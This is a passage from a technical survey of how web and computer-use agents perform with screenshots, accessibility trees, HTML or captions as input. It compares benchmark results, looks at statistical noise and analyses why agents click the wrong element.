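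Researchers often say they use screenshots because these show an agent things the page's code does not. In *WARC-Bench*, a benchmark of short tasks on recorded websites, Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a screenshot represents a modern page more faithfully than its text does, because pages contain icons, widgets and canvas drawing. Their own agent gets only screenshots. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans desktop, mobile and web, also uses screenshots by default, to avoid assuming that every application exposes clean data about its interface.

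These arguments concern what the text is likely to lack. Srivastava and colleagues did not run a text-only version of their agent, so their results cannot show how many tasks an agent fails because it lacks that information. WebArena is poorly suited to measuring this. Kwon and Lee chose it for their experiments partly because its accessibility trees are consistently good, and they warn that pages with canvas drawing or careless markup would give weaker cues. Text-only agents may therefore look better on WebArena than they would on much of the real web.

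### What is next to what, and what is in front

A page's code lists elements in the order the developer wrote them, and separate style rules decide where they appear on the screen. A price may appear under the right product in a screenshot but be far from it in the code. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on assistive agents, notes that screen-reader users face the same difficulty. They can reach each element, but this does not always tell them how the elements relate, which they need to know to understand the interface.

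An agent that can see the layout may still fail to use it. One VisualWebArena task starts on a page of tablecloths and asks for the red one in the second row. Two of the agents that received screenshots clicked a blue cloth in the first row, then gave up when they could not find an option to order it in red. None of the agents that Koh and colleagues tested completed the task.

A dialog that covers the page is a clearer test, because an agent that misses it can do nothing else. Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-Compressor*, describe a flight-booking page with a privacy dialog in front of it. They gave the page to the same VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, in three forms:

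- **As a screenshot.** The agent recognised the dialog and tried to deal with it, but its click coordinates were off. It kept missing until it ran out of steps.
- **As a linearised accessibility tree**, which is the tree flattened into a list, with the position and size of each element. The dialog's buttons appeared at the same level as the booking form behind them. The agent did not realise that the dialog blocked the form, and it kept trying to use elements it could not reach.
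- **As a compressed tree**, in which software had separated the dialog from the background. The agent first tried to close the dialog, then worked out that it had to set some switches, and confirmed its choices. It could then go on with the booking.

The tree in the second run contained every element's coordinates, so the agent had much of the page's geometry, but not the order in which elements were stacked. The software in the third run inferred this order without a screenshot. It compares the current list of elements with the one from the previous step. If most of the old elements are still there and new ones have appeared, the new ones may be a dialog, and roles such as "menu" or button names such as "Cancel" raise the score for a dialog. When there is no earlier screen, it looks for groups of elements with words like "cookie", "consent" and "accept".

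Takeshita and colleagues also measured success on OSWorld, a desktop benchmark that covers office programs, email, image editing and browsing. They ran 358 tasks, 44 of them in Chrome, and counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded.

| Input to Qwen3-VL-32B | All 358 tasks | 44 Chrome tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Linearised accessibility tree | 15.6% | 18.2% |
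| Lines of the tree that a small model judged relevant | 15.1% | 13.6% |
| Compressed tree | 20.7% | 25.0% |

The agent with screenshots did worst, although it understood the flight-booking case better than the agent with the plain tree. It had to work out click positions from the screenshot, while the others could read them from the text. The results in the table therefore depend at least as much on locating where to click as on understanding what the screenshot shows. The table also has no agent that received both the tree and a screenshot, which would be the natural way to find out what the screenshot adds.

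The compressed tree's lead over the plain tree does not come mainly from detecting dialogs. When Takeshita and colleagues used only the dialog detection, success fell to 13.4%, below that of the plain tree. The agent got past the dialogs but often failed afterwards. The full method also removes duplicates, groups elements by region and gives the centre of each element instead of its corner. On the Chrome tasks, it solved 11 and the plain tree solved eight, so the benchmark provides little evidence about websites in particular.

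Developers can mark an element in a page's code as a dialog that blocks the rest of the page. WebChallenger checks for this mark and, if it finds one, shows the model only the dialog. This check misses dialogs built from unmarked boxes. *Building Browser Agents*, a 2025 paper, reports that when the text given to the agent does not represent overlap correctly, the agent may click things in the background while a dialog is open. The agent may recover after an error message from the harness, but it will have wasted a step.

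A screenshot can also show the state of a control when the accessibility tree does not. An ordinary checkbox records in the code whether it is ticked, but a custom size button in a clothes shop may only get a darker border when selected. Unless the developer also records the selection as an attribute, the tree doesn't show which size is selected. Trees may also include elements that are currently hidden, which Takeshita and colleagues list among the faults of the trees they worked with. A screenshot leaves hidden elements out.

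### A long page in few tokens

Even when the code contains everything an agent needs, it may be too long. VLM developers scale images down before the model processes them, so a screenshot's token count depends little on how much the page contains. In Schiepanski and Piël's data, the average screenshot file was about four times as large as the page's HTML in bytes, but it took only about 2,300 tokens, compared with roughly 140,000 for the HTML.

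To test what this compression loses, they had a person solve 18 tasks on real websites, which produced 52 pages, each with a known next step. GPT-4o then had to name the right element or elements on each page. It didn't have to click anything or keep track of a long task, so the experiment measures fairly directly how usable each form of the page is.

| What GPT-4o received | Average tokens | Correct (of 52 pages) |
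|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | 139,780 | 22 |
| Shortened HTML | 21,130 | 38 |
| Plain screenshot | 2,290 | 1 |
| Marked screenshot with its list of elements | 3,780 | 35 |
| The list of elements alone | 1,460 | 32 |

The raw HTML did badly mainly because 42% of the pages were longer than GPT-4o's limit of 128,000 tokens. Schiepanski and Piël's software shortens the HTML by merging nested elements, dropping less useful attributes and cutting sentences, and every shortened page fitted within the limit. The shortened HTML did better than the marked screenshot by three pages out of 52, which could easily be chance. So could the three-page difference between the marked screenshot and its list alone.

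A plain screenshot takes few tokens, but it can lose detail. The screenshots covered the whole page, and when a long page is shrunk to a couple of thousand tokens, a small link can blur or vanish. The model also had to give the target's location on the picture, with a margin of 10 pixels on each side. Numbered marks printed on the screenshot avoid both problems, because a large number stays legible after shrinking and the model only has to repeat it.

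Some VLMs do much better with plain screenshots than one correct page out of 52. Srivastava and colleagues gave their agent screenshots of one 1,280 by 720 window at a time and let it scroll. On 200 tasks from real websites, GPT-4o completed 9.2% with this design, while Claude Sonnet 4.0, from 2025, completed 64.8%. On a separate set of 60 tasks, Claude completed 81.7% and people 87.1%. A screenshot's density therefore helps a model much more if the model can read and point at small details.

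Replacing an accessibility tree with a screenshot saves far fewer tokens than replacing raw HTML, and models respond to screenshots more slowly than the token count suggests. In Schiepanski and Piël's experiment, GPT-4o took 3.4 times as long to respond to the marked screenshot as to the list of elements alone, and slightly longer than to the raw HTML.

### Does the model that acts have to see?

The evidence so far shows that an agent needs some of the information visible on the page, but another model could look at the page and pass that information on in words. Hwang and colleagues reached their 48.7% on VisualWebArena this way, with the text-only GLM-4-32B choosing the actions and a much smaller VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, looking at the pages.

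At each step, the harness prepares the page for the text-only model in stages:

1. It splits the page into sections along the structure of the DOM, such as a navigation bar, a list of products or a review form. Each section gets a one-sentence summary, and the VLM writes these with the section in view.
2. The text-only model reads the summaries and picks the sections that look relevant to the task.
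3. It then reads the full text of those sections, along with the VLM's descriptions of the images in them, and notes down what matters. In a long list, it first picks the promising items, 25 at a time.
4. It condenses the notes into a paragraph, which becomes its observation of the page.
5. It chooses an action from a numbered list. Some of these actions are whole routines, such as filling in a form, which the harness carries out with several smaller calls to the model.

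If the instruction includes a picture, the VLM describes it once at the start, and the harness adds the description to the instruction. The VLM also receives the instruction and a screenshot of the current page, so it can describe what the task is likely to need. When an action changes something without opening a new page, the VLM describes the difference it sees.

WebChallenger did slightly better than Mobile-Agent-v3.5, which completed 46.6% of the same benchmark using a 32-billion-parameter VLM that its developers trained further for operating interfaces. WebChallenger also did far better than a plain GPT-4o agent, which completed 26.7%. Most of these tasks probably don't require a model to see the page directly, since a text-only model kept up.

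The comparison is seriously confounded, however, because WebChallenger explores each website before the first task. It visits up to 500 pages, no more than two links from the homepage, and records what each page contains and what each menu opens. During a task, the agent can jump straight to pages it has bookmarked, and it knows what is in a menu before opening it. VisualWebArena uses only three main sites, so all the tasks benefit from records that most of the other agents did not have.

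Hwang and colleagues measured the map's effect only on the 165-task WebArena subset, whose tasks do not depend on images. Removing the map lowered success by 7.6 points overall, with a 13-point drop on the shop and no change on the forum. VisualWebArena includes versions of both sites, so the map probably helped there too, though nobody has measured how much. Replacing the staged reading of the page with one long prompt lowered success more, by 17.6 points.

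The result is good evidence that a strong text-only agent can do well on visual tasks with a small VLM's help, but it does not rule out that seeing the images directly would help more. Testing that would require giving the decision model the images while keeping the same harness and map, which is impossible with GLM-4-32B because it does not accept images.

### What captions leave out

Experiments outside the web also suggest that good descriptions give a model most of what it needs. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), a text-only reasoning model with 8 billion parameters received only captions and questions. It answered over 75% of the questions correctly when the captions came from VLMs with 32 and 72 billion parameters. In *SMMBench*, a 2026 benchmark of how well agents use remembered material from several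 sources, replacing images with captions preserved most of the performance but left a measurable gap.

How much a screenshot adds beyond a caption depends on the detail the task needs. A captioning model usually describes an image before the agent's task is known, so it describes whatever stands out. The skyline caption was accurate but didn't help the agent. In another of Koh and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4 with captions had to add a poster with waves to a wish list. It chose a poster whose caption mentioned a lighthouse, looked at the wish list, found no mention of waves, and removed the poster.

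Telling the captioning model what to look for helps. *MemEye*, a 2026 benchmark of agents' memory for images, compared ordinary captions with longer ones from a prompt that was tailored to the kind of task and asked for exhaustive detail. On 40 questions about a scene or a region of a picture, the longer captions raised one text-based memory system's score from 0.425 to 0.595, equal to that of the same kind of system with images. On 80 questions that depended on a particular object or on fine detail, the score rose from 0.235 to 0.387 but stayed below the score with images. The longer captions still missed small print, fine texture, exact colour and the identity of individual objects.

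These are common requirements in a shop or a second-hand market. Identity is the hardest of them to describe. Suppose a task shows a photo and asks for the post that contains it, and *k* posts on the page have pictures with the same caption. If nothing else distinguishes the posts, a model that reads only captions has a 1 in *k* chance of choosing the right one, however well it reasons. This limit doesn't apply to a model that sees the pictures. In one task of this kind, GPT-4V with set-of-marks had to block the user who had posted a certain picture. It found the forum for memes, picked out the picture from many others on the page, and blocked the user who had posted it.

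Longer captions reduce this problem, but they use up the token savings, and the system has to write a caption for every image that might matter. WebChallenger limits the work by ignoring images smaller than 50 by 50 pixels. This excludes most toolbar icons, which are likely to lack a name in the code.

The choice of captioning model also matters. *CaptionQA*, a 2025 benchmark with 33,027 multiple-choice questions, has a language model answer questions about pictures, including product photos, from captions alone. Some VLMs that score almost the same when they answer questions about an image directly differ greatly on this test, with drops of up to 32% in how useful their captions are. A VLM that can see a detail may still leave it out of a caption. Hwang and colleagues tried several decision models in WebChallenger but did not report VisualWebArena results with a different captioning model,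 so it is unknown how much of the 48.7% depends on their small VLM.

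## When do images add little or nothing?

A screenshot raises an agent's success when it shows something that the agent's text input lacks. On many office and look-up tasks, the text already contains the names, dates and buttons the agent needs. Several groups have tested adding screenshots in such cases while keeping the model and tasks fixed, and most of the gains were a few percentage points, which chance can produce in experiments of this size. Changes to the text input have raised or lowered success by much more.

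### Office chores on one platform

In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto and colleagues ran 15 model configurations on the same 330 WorkArena tasks. The tasks cover 33 types of chore, such as sorting a list, creating a record or ordering equipment, with ten variants of each. Agents received the accessibility tree, the page's HTML, or the tree with a screenshot. All agents picked elements by number, so none had to work out from a screenshot where to click.

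| Model | Success with the tree | Change with tree and screenshot | Change with HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 55.8% | +3.9 | +17.5 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 49.1% | +6.7 | +8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | +1.2 | +14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, long reasoning | 45.5% | +3.0 | +11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, short reasoning | 28.5% | +4.2 | +6.0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 39.7% | – | −7.6 |
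| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | 46.7% | – | −7.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning | 33.6% | – | −8.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 46.4% | – | −18.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 20.0% | – | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 45.0% | −0.2 | −5.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Thinking | 33.2% | +0.7 | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct | 22.7% | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2% | – | −14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | – | +1.2 |

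The changes are in percentage points, and a dash marks a model that accepts no images. "Reasoning" is how much text a model may write for itself before it answers.

Adding a screenshot changed scores by −0.2 to +6.7 points across the eight configurations that accept images, with an average of +2.7. HTML had much larger effects, adding 6.0 to 17.5 points for GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and lowering the scores of eight of the other ten configurations. More reasoning roughly doubled the gain from HTML for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, but did not similarly increase the gain from the screenshot.

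Enomoto and colleagues explain the pattern by model capability, treating proprietary models as strong and open models as weak. The figures fit this only loosely. o3-mini is proprietary but lost 7.6 points with HTML. With the tree, gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning scored slightly above Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet switching to HTML lowered its score by 18.8 points and raised Gemini's by 11.2. The results probably depend on how well a model handles an input of about 57,000 tokens, which its score on short inputs does not predict well.

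Some of HTML's lead also comes from notation. In the main comparison, the tree was an indented outline and the HTML kept its usual tags. When the researchers put both in tags, GPT-5.1's gain from HTML fell from 17.5 to 13.3 points. When they indented both, Gemini's fell from 11.2 to 2.7 points. Notation changed the size of the effect but not its direction for any of the models they checked.

### How much of this could be chance?

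An agent that would solve 55% of an endless supply of such tasks will rarely score exactly 55% on 330 of them. The usual size of the error, called the standard error, depends on the success rate *p* and the number of tasks *n*:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.55 × 0.45 / 330) ≈ 2.7 points

Both scores in a comparison have errors, so the standard error of the gap between them is about 3.9 points. By the usual convention, a gap must be about twice that, or 7.6 points, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. All eight screenshot effects are smaller than 7.6 points. Four of the five HTML gains for the strong models are larger (8.8, 11.2, 14.6 and 17.5 points), and so are the heavy losses of gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-70B.

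This test is somewhat too strict, because both agents attempted the same tasks and a task that is easy for one is usually easy for the other. If the two runs disagree on a share *d* of the tasks and their scores differ by *g*, the standard error of the gap is √((*d* − *g*²) / *n*). *d* cannot be calculated from the published success rates. If it were 20%, the standard error would be about 2.5 points and the threshold about 4.8 points. GPT-5.1's 6.7-point gain at low reasoning would then pass the test, but the other seven screenshot effects would still fail.

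Taken together, the eight results hint at a small real benefit, since seven are positive. Eight fair coin flips would produce at least seven heads only 3.5% of the time. The eight runs are not independent, though, because they share their tasks and two of the models appear twice. An experiment would need roughly 2,150 tasks, more than six times as many as this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.7 points, again assuming that the runs disagree on a fifth of the tasks.

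Each chore also comes in ten variants. An agent that can filter one list can probably filter the other nine, so the 330 tasks carry less information than 330 unrelated ones would. If all ten variants always succeeded or failed together, there would in effect be only 33 tasks, and the standard error of a single score would be 8.7 points. This is a serious problem only for claims that go beyond these 33 chores to office work in general.

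Many papers calculate error margins as if each task were an independent coin flip. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) find that these margins can miss the true value more than half the time. They recommend estimating the margin by recomputing the score on many random resamples of the data, resampling whole task templates as well as individual runs.

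HTML's gains on WorkArena show why this matters. GPT-5.1 at high reasoning solved 58 more tasks with HTML than with the tree, and a net 51 of those came from filtering and sorting lists, which make up 12 of the 33 types. For Claude, filtering alone accounts for 39 of 48. GPT-5.1 did slightly worse with HTML at creating records. So the gain on lists is far too large to be chance, but a company whose staff rarely filter lists might see little of it. (The paper's category figures for two of the Qwen models do not add up to their totals, so they are no use for this purpose.)

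D'Oro and colleagues also tested a script that replays a strong model's successful run without looking at the screen. On the desktop benchmark OSWorld, where every task starts from the same state, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On their own benchmark, which varies the data, the appearance and the starting screen, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. An agent that has memorized the steps gains nothing from any observation, so comparing inputs on unchanging benchmarks could understate the value of good observations.

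### Why HTML helped some models and hurt others

To find out how the extra text affected the agents, Enomoto and colleagues grouped the actions that the browser rejected by error message. They compared GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-20b, each with the tree and with HTML. With HTML, GPT-5.1 and Gemini had fewer rejected actions, while gpt-oss-20b had more. Two kinds of error account for most of these changes.

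One such error is clicking a covered button. Every model made fewer of these clicks when given HTML, and the stronger models had the largest drop. The HTML in this experiment included each element's *z-index*, which determines which of two overlapping elements is in front. Enomoto and colleagues think the stronger models used these values to work out which buttons were covered, but they did not test this directly by rerunning the tasks without the values.

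The other mistake is inventing element numbers, as when a model writes `click('412')` on a page with no element 412. gpt-oss-20b did this far more often with HTML, which was about eight times as long as the tree, while GPT-5.1 hardly changed. Gemini invented many more numbers with a short reasoning budget but avoided this with a long one. For gpt-oss-20b, the weak model, these mistakes outweighed any benefit from knowing which buttons were covered.

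One would expect a screenshot to reveal covered buttons. Here the HTML gave the model similar information as text, though in a far longer input. The error counts cover only the tree and HTML runs, so it is unknown whether screenshots also prevented clicks on covered buttons. The study also did not test HTML and a screenshot together, which would show whether a screenshot still helps once the text includes the layout.

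### Business software with patchy labels

WorkArena covers a single platform, while *EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has 1,756 tasks on six business systems for customer records, project tracking, IT equipment and support requests. It compares three types of input for the open VLM Qwen2.5-VL-32B and for two agents made by training it further. EntAgent-SFT learned by imitating successful runs, and EntAgent-RL then went through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The scores are averages over the six systems.

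| Model | Tree | Screenshot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, no further training | 27.2% | 10.7% | 22.3% |
| EntAgent-SFT | 33.2% | 15.3% | 48.2% |
| EntAgent-RL | 35.2% | 15.6% | 53.7% |

All three models scored 16 to 20 points higher with the tree alone than with the screenshot alone. Takeshita and colleagues also found that the tree alone did better than the screenshot alone on desktop tasks. Adding the screenshot to the tree raised the trained agents' scores by 15.0 and 18.5 points but lowered the original model's by 4.9 points.

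Training probably explains much of that contrast. The standard observation in EntWorld is a screenshot with a tree, and if the trained agents learned on that combination, they had never practised with only one of the two. In that case, the 18.5 points overstate how much a screenshot would help an agent that hadn't learned to rely on it. The original model's result is closer to those of the open Qwen models on WorkArena, which gained almost nothing from a screenshot.

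The averages also hide large differences between systems. On ZenTao, a project tracker, EntAgent-RL completed 14.4% of tasks with the accessibility tree, 19.3% with the screenshot and 56.1% with both, so each input must have supplied something that the other lacked. On OpenProject, also a project tracker, adding the screenshot cut the original model's success from 49.3% to 23.0%. Mo and colleagues argue that visual understanding is critical for business software because its accessibility trees are often incomplete. The ZenTao results support this argument, but the original model's success with the tree alone on OpenProject shows that some business software has usable trees.

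### One shop in six designs

*TimeWarp* also compares results with the model held fixed. The benchmark has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions modelled on different eras of the web. The versions have the same content and tasks and differ only in design and code. The table gives each model's average success rate, with its worst and best versions in brackets.

| Input | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
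|---|---|---|
| HTML | 24.3% (20.4–27.8) | 15.3% (12.6–19.7) |
| Accessibility tree | 23.0% (19.4–27.5) | 18.3% (15.2–21.7) |
| Set-of-marks screenshot | about 12% (2.6–21.4) | about 11% (7.4–14.8) |
| Plain screenshot | 0.6% (0.3–1.3) | 8.8% (8.1–10.7) |

Both models did better with text than with pictures, even though some of the shop tasks require looking at product photos. Qwen's success rate with marked screenshots also depended heavily on the design, at 2.6% on the oldest version and 21.4% on the fourth. Old pages have awkward layouts, such as a search box at the bottom or no table of contents, but their code is simple. *TimeWarp* says text probably held up better because a site's design can change completely while its code stays fairly similar.

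The best result without further training came from Qwen3-4B Thinking, a text-only model with half as many parameters as Qwen3-VL-8B. It completed 29.2% of the tasks from HTML, while people completed 97.1%.

All of these models are small, and small models tend to be poor at reading screenshots. The experiment also replaced the text with a screenshot, whereas Enomoto and colleagues added a screenshot to the text. An agent can do much worse with only a screenshot and still do slightly better with both, so the *TimeWarp* results are not evidence against including a screenshot alongside the tree.

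### Text-only agents that beat agents with screenshots

Some text-only agents also outscore agents with vision. *Agent-E* (Abuelsaad, Akkil et al., 2024) reports that its text-only agent beat the original WebVoyager screenshot agent by 16 points. The true lead is probably nearer 14, because the paper compares human judges' score for Agent-E with an automatic judge's score for WebVoyager, which was lower than the human judges' score for WebVoyager. The researchers also moved some expired dates in the tasks forward by eight months.

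Agent-E uses a planner to break the task into steps and a second component to operate the browser. Depending on the step, the second component can request the page as plain text, as a list of input fields and buttons, or in full. After each click, ordinary software reports what changed on the page, such as a menu opening. Agent-E and the screenshot agent both ran on versions of GPT-4 Turbo, so Agent-E's lead comes mainly from this design.

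Agent-E was far ahead on several sites with a lot of text, where He and colleagues had already found that screenshots added little. On GitHub it completed 82.9% of the tasks against 63.4% for the screenshot agent, and on ESPN 77.3% against 38.6%. It fell behind on the two sites with complicated calendars:

| Site | Agent-E (text only) | WebVoyager agent (screenshots) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flights | 35.7% | 59.5% |
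| Booking | 27.3% | 43.2% |

On Booking, Agent-E gave a wrong answer or took a wrong action without noticing in 68.2% of the tasks. On Google Flights, it usually recognised its failures. Abuelsaad and colleagues list images, canvas drawings and embedded pages among what it could not read. So good engineering made up for the lack of images on most sites, but not on the sites where He and colleagues had measured some of the largest gains from vision.

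In *AgentOccam*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) improved a text-only agent just by changing what it reads and what it may do. They removed repetitive text from the page, loaded whole pages so the agent did not have to scroll, and dropped actions it tended to misuse, such as hovering. They also let it keep notes and a plan it could revise. Together, these changes raised success on WebArena's 812 tasks by 26.6 points over a plain agent, from about 16.5% to about 43%. That is nearly three times the gain Koh and colleagues got from captions, screenshots and marks together on VisualWebArena, although the two benchmarks differ too much for an exact comparison.

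By 2026, better models could achieve much of this gain on their own. Kwon and Lee report that GPT-5.1 completes 45.2% of WebArena tasks with an unprocessed accessibility tree. Their method groups the tree's elements into regions, describes each region's purpose, and shows the agent only the relevant regions in full. This shortened observations by 30% for GPT-5.1 and 52% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The evidence that it improves success rates is weaker. GPT-5.1 rose to 47.5%, a gain of about one standard error, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 39.4% to 41.6%.

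The tokens can also be used to keep a record of earlier pages. In the WorkArena study, GPT-5.1 at high reasoning gained 3.0 points from adding the trees from the previous four steps, close to the 3.9 it gained from a screenshot. Gemini with short reasoning gained 10.9 points from the earlier trees and 4.2 from a screenshot. Agents with a record of earlier pages were less likely to repeat their last action.

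Schiepanski and Piël conclude that images add little, but their 52 saved pages are too few to show this. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of removing the picture from a marked screenshot runs from an 18.0-point loss to a 7.1-point gain, so the picture could have added as much as 18 points. Their evidence that the structure of the text matters is stronger. Success was 73% with shortened HTML but 46% when the page was flattened into Markdown, a simple text format, and that gap is far too large to be chance.

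### Different inputs solve different tasks

An agent can get the same average score with two kinds of input and still succeed on different tasks with each. Xu, Kordi and colleagues (2024), in *Tur[k]ingBench*, found an early sign of this. They collected 158 web pages on which researchers had once paid people to do small jobs, such as judging whether two sentences agree. The agent has to read the instructions on the page and fill in the fields. The score is the average quality of its answers, not a success rate.

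GPT-4 with vision scored 41.7 and text-only GPT-4 scored 39.3, both with the full HTML and seven worked examples. That gap is small compared with the effect of the examples, since the text-only model scored 18.7 with only one. But the two models differed noticeably on nine of the 16 tasks, and Xu and colleagues call their abilities complementary. They could not find what the tasks that favoured vision had in common, and visually rich pages did not consistently favour it. As in other 2024 experiments, the model changed along with the input, so some of the differences may not be due to the images.

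*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger experiment that keeps the model fixed. It has 2,910 short tasks on single parts of a web page, such as a date picker or a menu. Every agent received a screenshot. In one condition it had only the screenshot and clicked by coordinates, and in another it also had the accessibility tree and referred to elements by number. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of adding text and an easier way of clicking.

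GPT-5 mini depended heavily on the tree, completing 83.1% of the tasks with it and 48.9% without. GPT-5.4 did slightly better without it, at 83.8% against 81.5%. For GPT-5.4, the order depended on how crowded the page was:

| GPT-5.4 on pages with | Screenshot only | Screenshot and tree |
|---|---|---|
| No clutter | 86.1% | 81.6% |
| Medium clutter | 72.6% | 82.3% |

Across the models, 123 tasks usually succeeded with the tree and failed without it, while 52 did the reverse. Agents more often needed the text, but it seems to have hindered them on those 52 tasks. Guan and colleagues likewise found that marking screenshots with numbered boxes helped models that were weak at clicking on plain screenshots but lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

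### Which input to choose

The best input depends on the task, the model, the site and the budget. Taking token use into account can reverse a choice based on success alone. For GPT-5.1 at high reasoning on WorkArena, HTML added 17.5 points and a screenshot added 3.9. Over ten steps, however, the HTML takes about 500,000 extra tokens and the screenshots about 7,000. If the 3.9 points are real, the screenshot adds about 15 times as much success per token.

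| Condition | Input the evidence favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The task depends on photos or on writing inside them | Text and screenshot, or detailed captions | Koh and colleagues; Hwang and colleagues |
| Text task, strong model, generous budget | HTML with layout information | Enomoto and colleagues, one platform, mostly on lists |
| Text task, strong model, tight budget | Accessibility tree, with a screenshot as a cheap extra | Enomoto and colleagues; the screenshot's gain is within noise |
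| Small or older model | Accessibility tree alone | Enomoto and colleagues; *TimeWarp*; Mo and colleagues |
| Model trained on tree and screenshot together | Both | Mo and colleagues |
| Labels missing or unreliable | Both, or the screenshot alone where no tree exists | Mo and colleagues on ZenTao; *OS-Omni*, which tests with screenshots only for this reason |
| Calendars and similar controls | Screenshot with element numbers | He and colleagues; Abuelsaad and colleagues |
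| Crowded page | Screenshot and tree | Guan and colleagues |

The rows can conflict. For example, a small model on a badly labelled site needs the image but uses it poorly. On ZenTao, the untrained Qwen model completed fewer than 8% of the tasks whichever of the three inputs it was given.

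## Why does an agent that has chosen the right step still click the wrong thing?

An agent can correctly decide to press "Search" and still press something else, because it has to translate that decision into a specific element or point on the screen. In early 2024, such grounding errors made a leading web agent fail about a quarter of the live tasks that its plans could have solved. The strongest models of 2026 rarely miss, even on small icons. Smaller models that work from screenshots still miss, and they often continue as if they had clicked the right thing.

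### Letting a person do the clicking

Zheng and colleagues measured the cost of grounding by having people do it. Their agent, SeeAct, ran on GPT-4V and planned each step from the task, its earlier actions and a screenshot, without the page's HTML. In the oracle condition, a person carried out the planned step. In the other conditions, the harness had to find the right element with further help from GPT-4V, in one of three ways:

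- **Element attributes.** GPT-4V also writes down the element's type and the exact text on it. A program searches the DOM for a match, and if it finds several, GPT-4V chooses among them.
- **Textual choices.** A small ranking model picks the 50 most promising elements on the page. GPT-4V gets them as snippets of HTML in a multiple-choice question, 17 at a time, with "none of these" as an extra option.
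- **Image annotation.** The harness draws a red box around each candidate on the screenshot, with a number at the box's bottom-left corner. GPT-4V answers with the number, or with "NA" if its target has no box.

Zheng and colleagues first compared these on recorded pages from Mind2Web, using 30 tasks from each of three test sets. A step counted as correct only if the agent chose the same element and operation as the person in the recording.

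| Who or what found the element | New tasks | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element attributes | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| Image annotation | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Textual choices | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| A person (oracle) | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

The best automatic method, textual choices, fell 20 to 32 points short of the oracle. Every comparison used the same kind of plans, so most of that gap comes from finding the element.

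They then ran 90 tasks on live websites while a person watched each run, blocked risky actions and decided whether the agent had succeeded. SeeAct completed 51.1% of the tasks (46 of 90) with oracle grounding and 37.8% (34) with textual choices. Text-only GPT-4 completed 13.3% (12).

Grounding errors lowered success by 13 points on live sites, compared with 20 to 30 in offline replay tests. The live gap is smaller partly because replay tests penalise good alternative routes, and partly because an agent on a live site can recover from a bad click. The 13-point gap is 12 tasks, which on its own could plausibly be chance, but it is in the same direction as the offline results.

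Comparing SeeAct's 51.1% with text-only GPT-4's 13.3% is somewhat unfair, because a person did the clicking for SeeAct in that test, while text-only GPT-4 had to pick its own elements. SeeAct's 37.8% is a fairer figure, since both agents then chose from the same ranking model's candidates, and it is still 24 points above text-only GPT-4. The 51.1% probably also overstates the quality of SeeAct's plans a little, because a person can guess what the model meant by a vague description.

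The automatic methods failed in different ways. Matching by attributes failed when an element had no text, or when the text a person would associate with it belonged to a neighbouring element. Textual choices failed on pages with several identical buttons. One page had a row of "Schedule" buttons with identical HTML, and GPT-4V tended to choose the first option that seemed to fit.

### Why numbered boxes failed in one experiment and helped in another

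The weak results for image annotation are surprising, because the method is essentially set-of-marks, which gave Koh and colleagues' agents their best scores on VisualWebArena. To find out what went wrong, Zheng and colleagues randomly sampled 100 steps in which GPT-4V had described the right element but given the wrong number.

In 54 of them, the element had no box. GPT-4V should have answered "NA", but it reported a box anyway and made up its number. In the other 46, it found the element inside its box but gave the number of a different box, often a neighbouring one.

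The way the harness presented the elements encouraged the first mistake. The ranking model sometimes left the target out of its 50 candidates. The harness then split the candidates into groups of 17, so if it went through every group, "NA" was the right answer for at least two of the three. A model that is reluctant to answer "NA" will do badly on such a test, however well it understands the page. In VisualWebArena, a program marked every element the agent could interact with, so "NA" was seldom the right answer.

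The mistakes between neighbouring elements have more to do with label placement and crowding. Mind2Web pages have about 500 to 600 elements on average, and a number at the corner of one box can sit right against the next box. The offline screenshots could also be very long, so the live runs with oracle grounding used only the visible part of the page.

Tests with numbers, single letters and pairs of letters as labels, each at the bottom-left or bottom centre of the box, gave step success rates between 17.2% and 24.3%. Numbers at the bottom-left did best and became the standard choice, but all six versions did much worse than textual choices.

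The most important difference is probably that Koh and colleagues' agents also had a text list of the elements with their numbers, which SeeAct's image annotation lacked. GPT-4V could find "Add to cart" in the list and copy its number without reading it off the picture. On Schiepanski and Piël's saved pages, GPT-4o did nearly as well without the picture, which suggests that such a list matters a great deal.

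The two groups also compared marks with different baselines. The small gain from marks in VisualWebArena was over a plain screenshot with an accessibility tree, whereas Zheng and colleagues compared marks alone with text choices. Both results are consistent with GPT-4V being much better at picking an element from text than at reading small labels off a crowded picture.

Marks can also cover up what the agent needs to see. For this reason, the makers of the pointing model MAI-UI gave each model they tested the unmarked picture alongside the marked one, as they describe in their 2026 post *Why your AI Agent keeps misclicking*. Once a model can click accurately by itself, marks may do more harm than good, as Guan and colleagues found with GPT-5.4.

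### How a model learns to point

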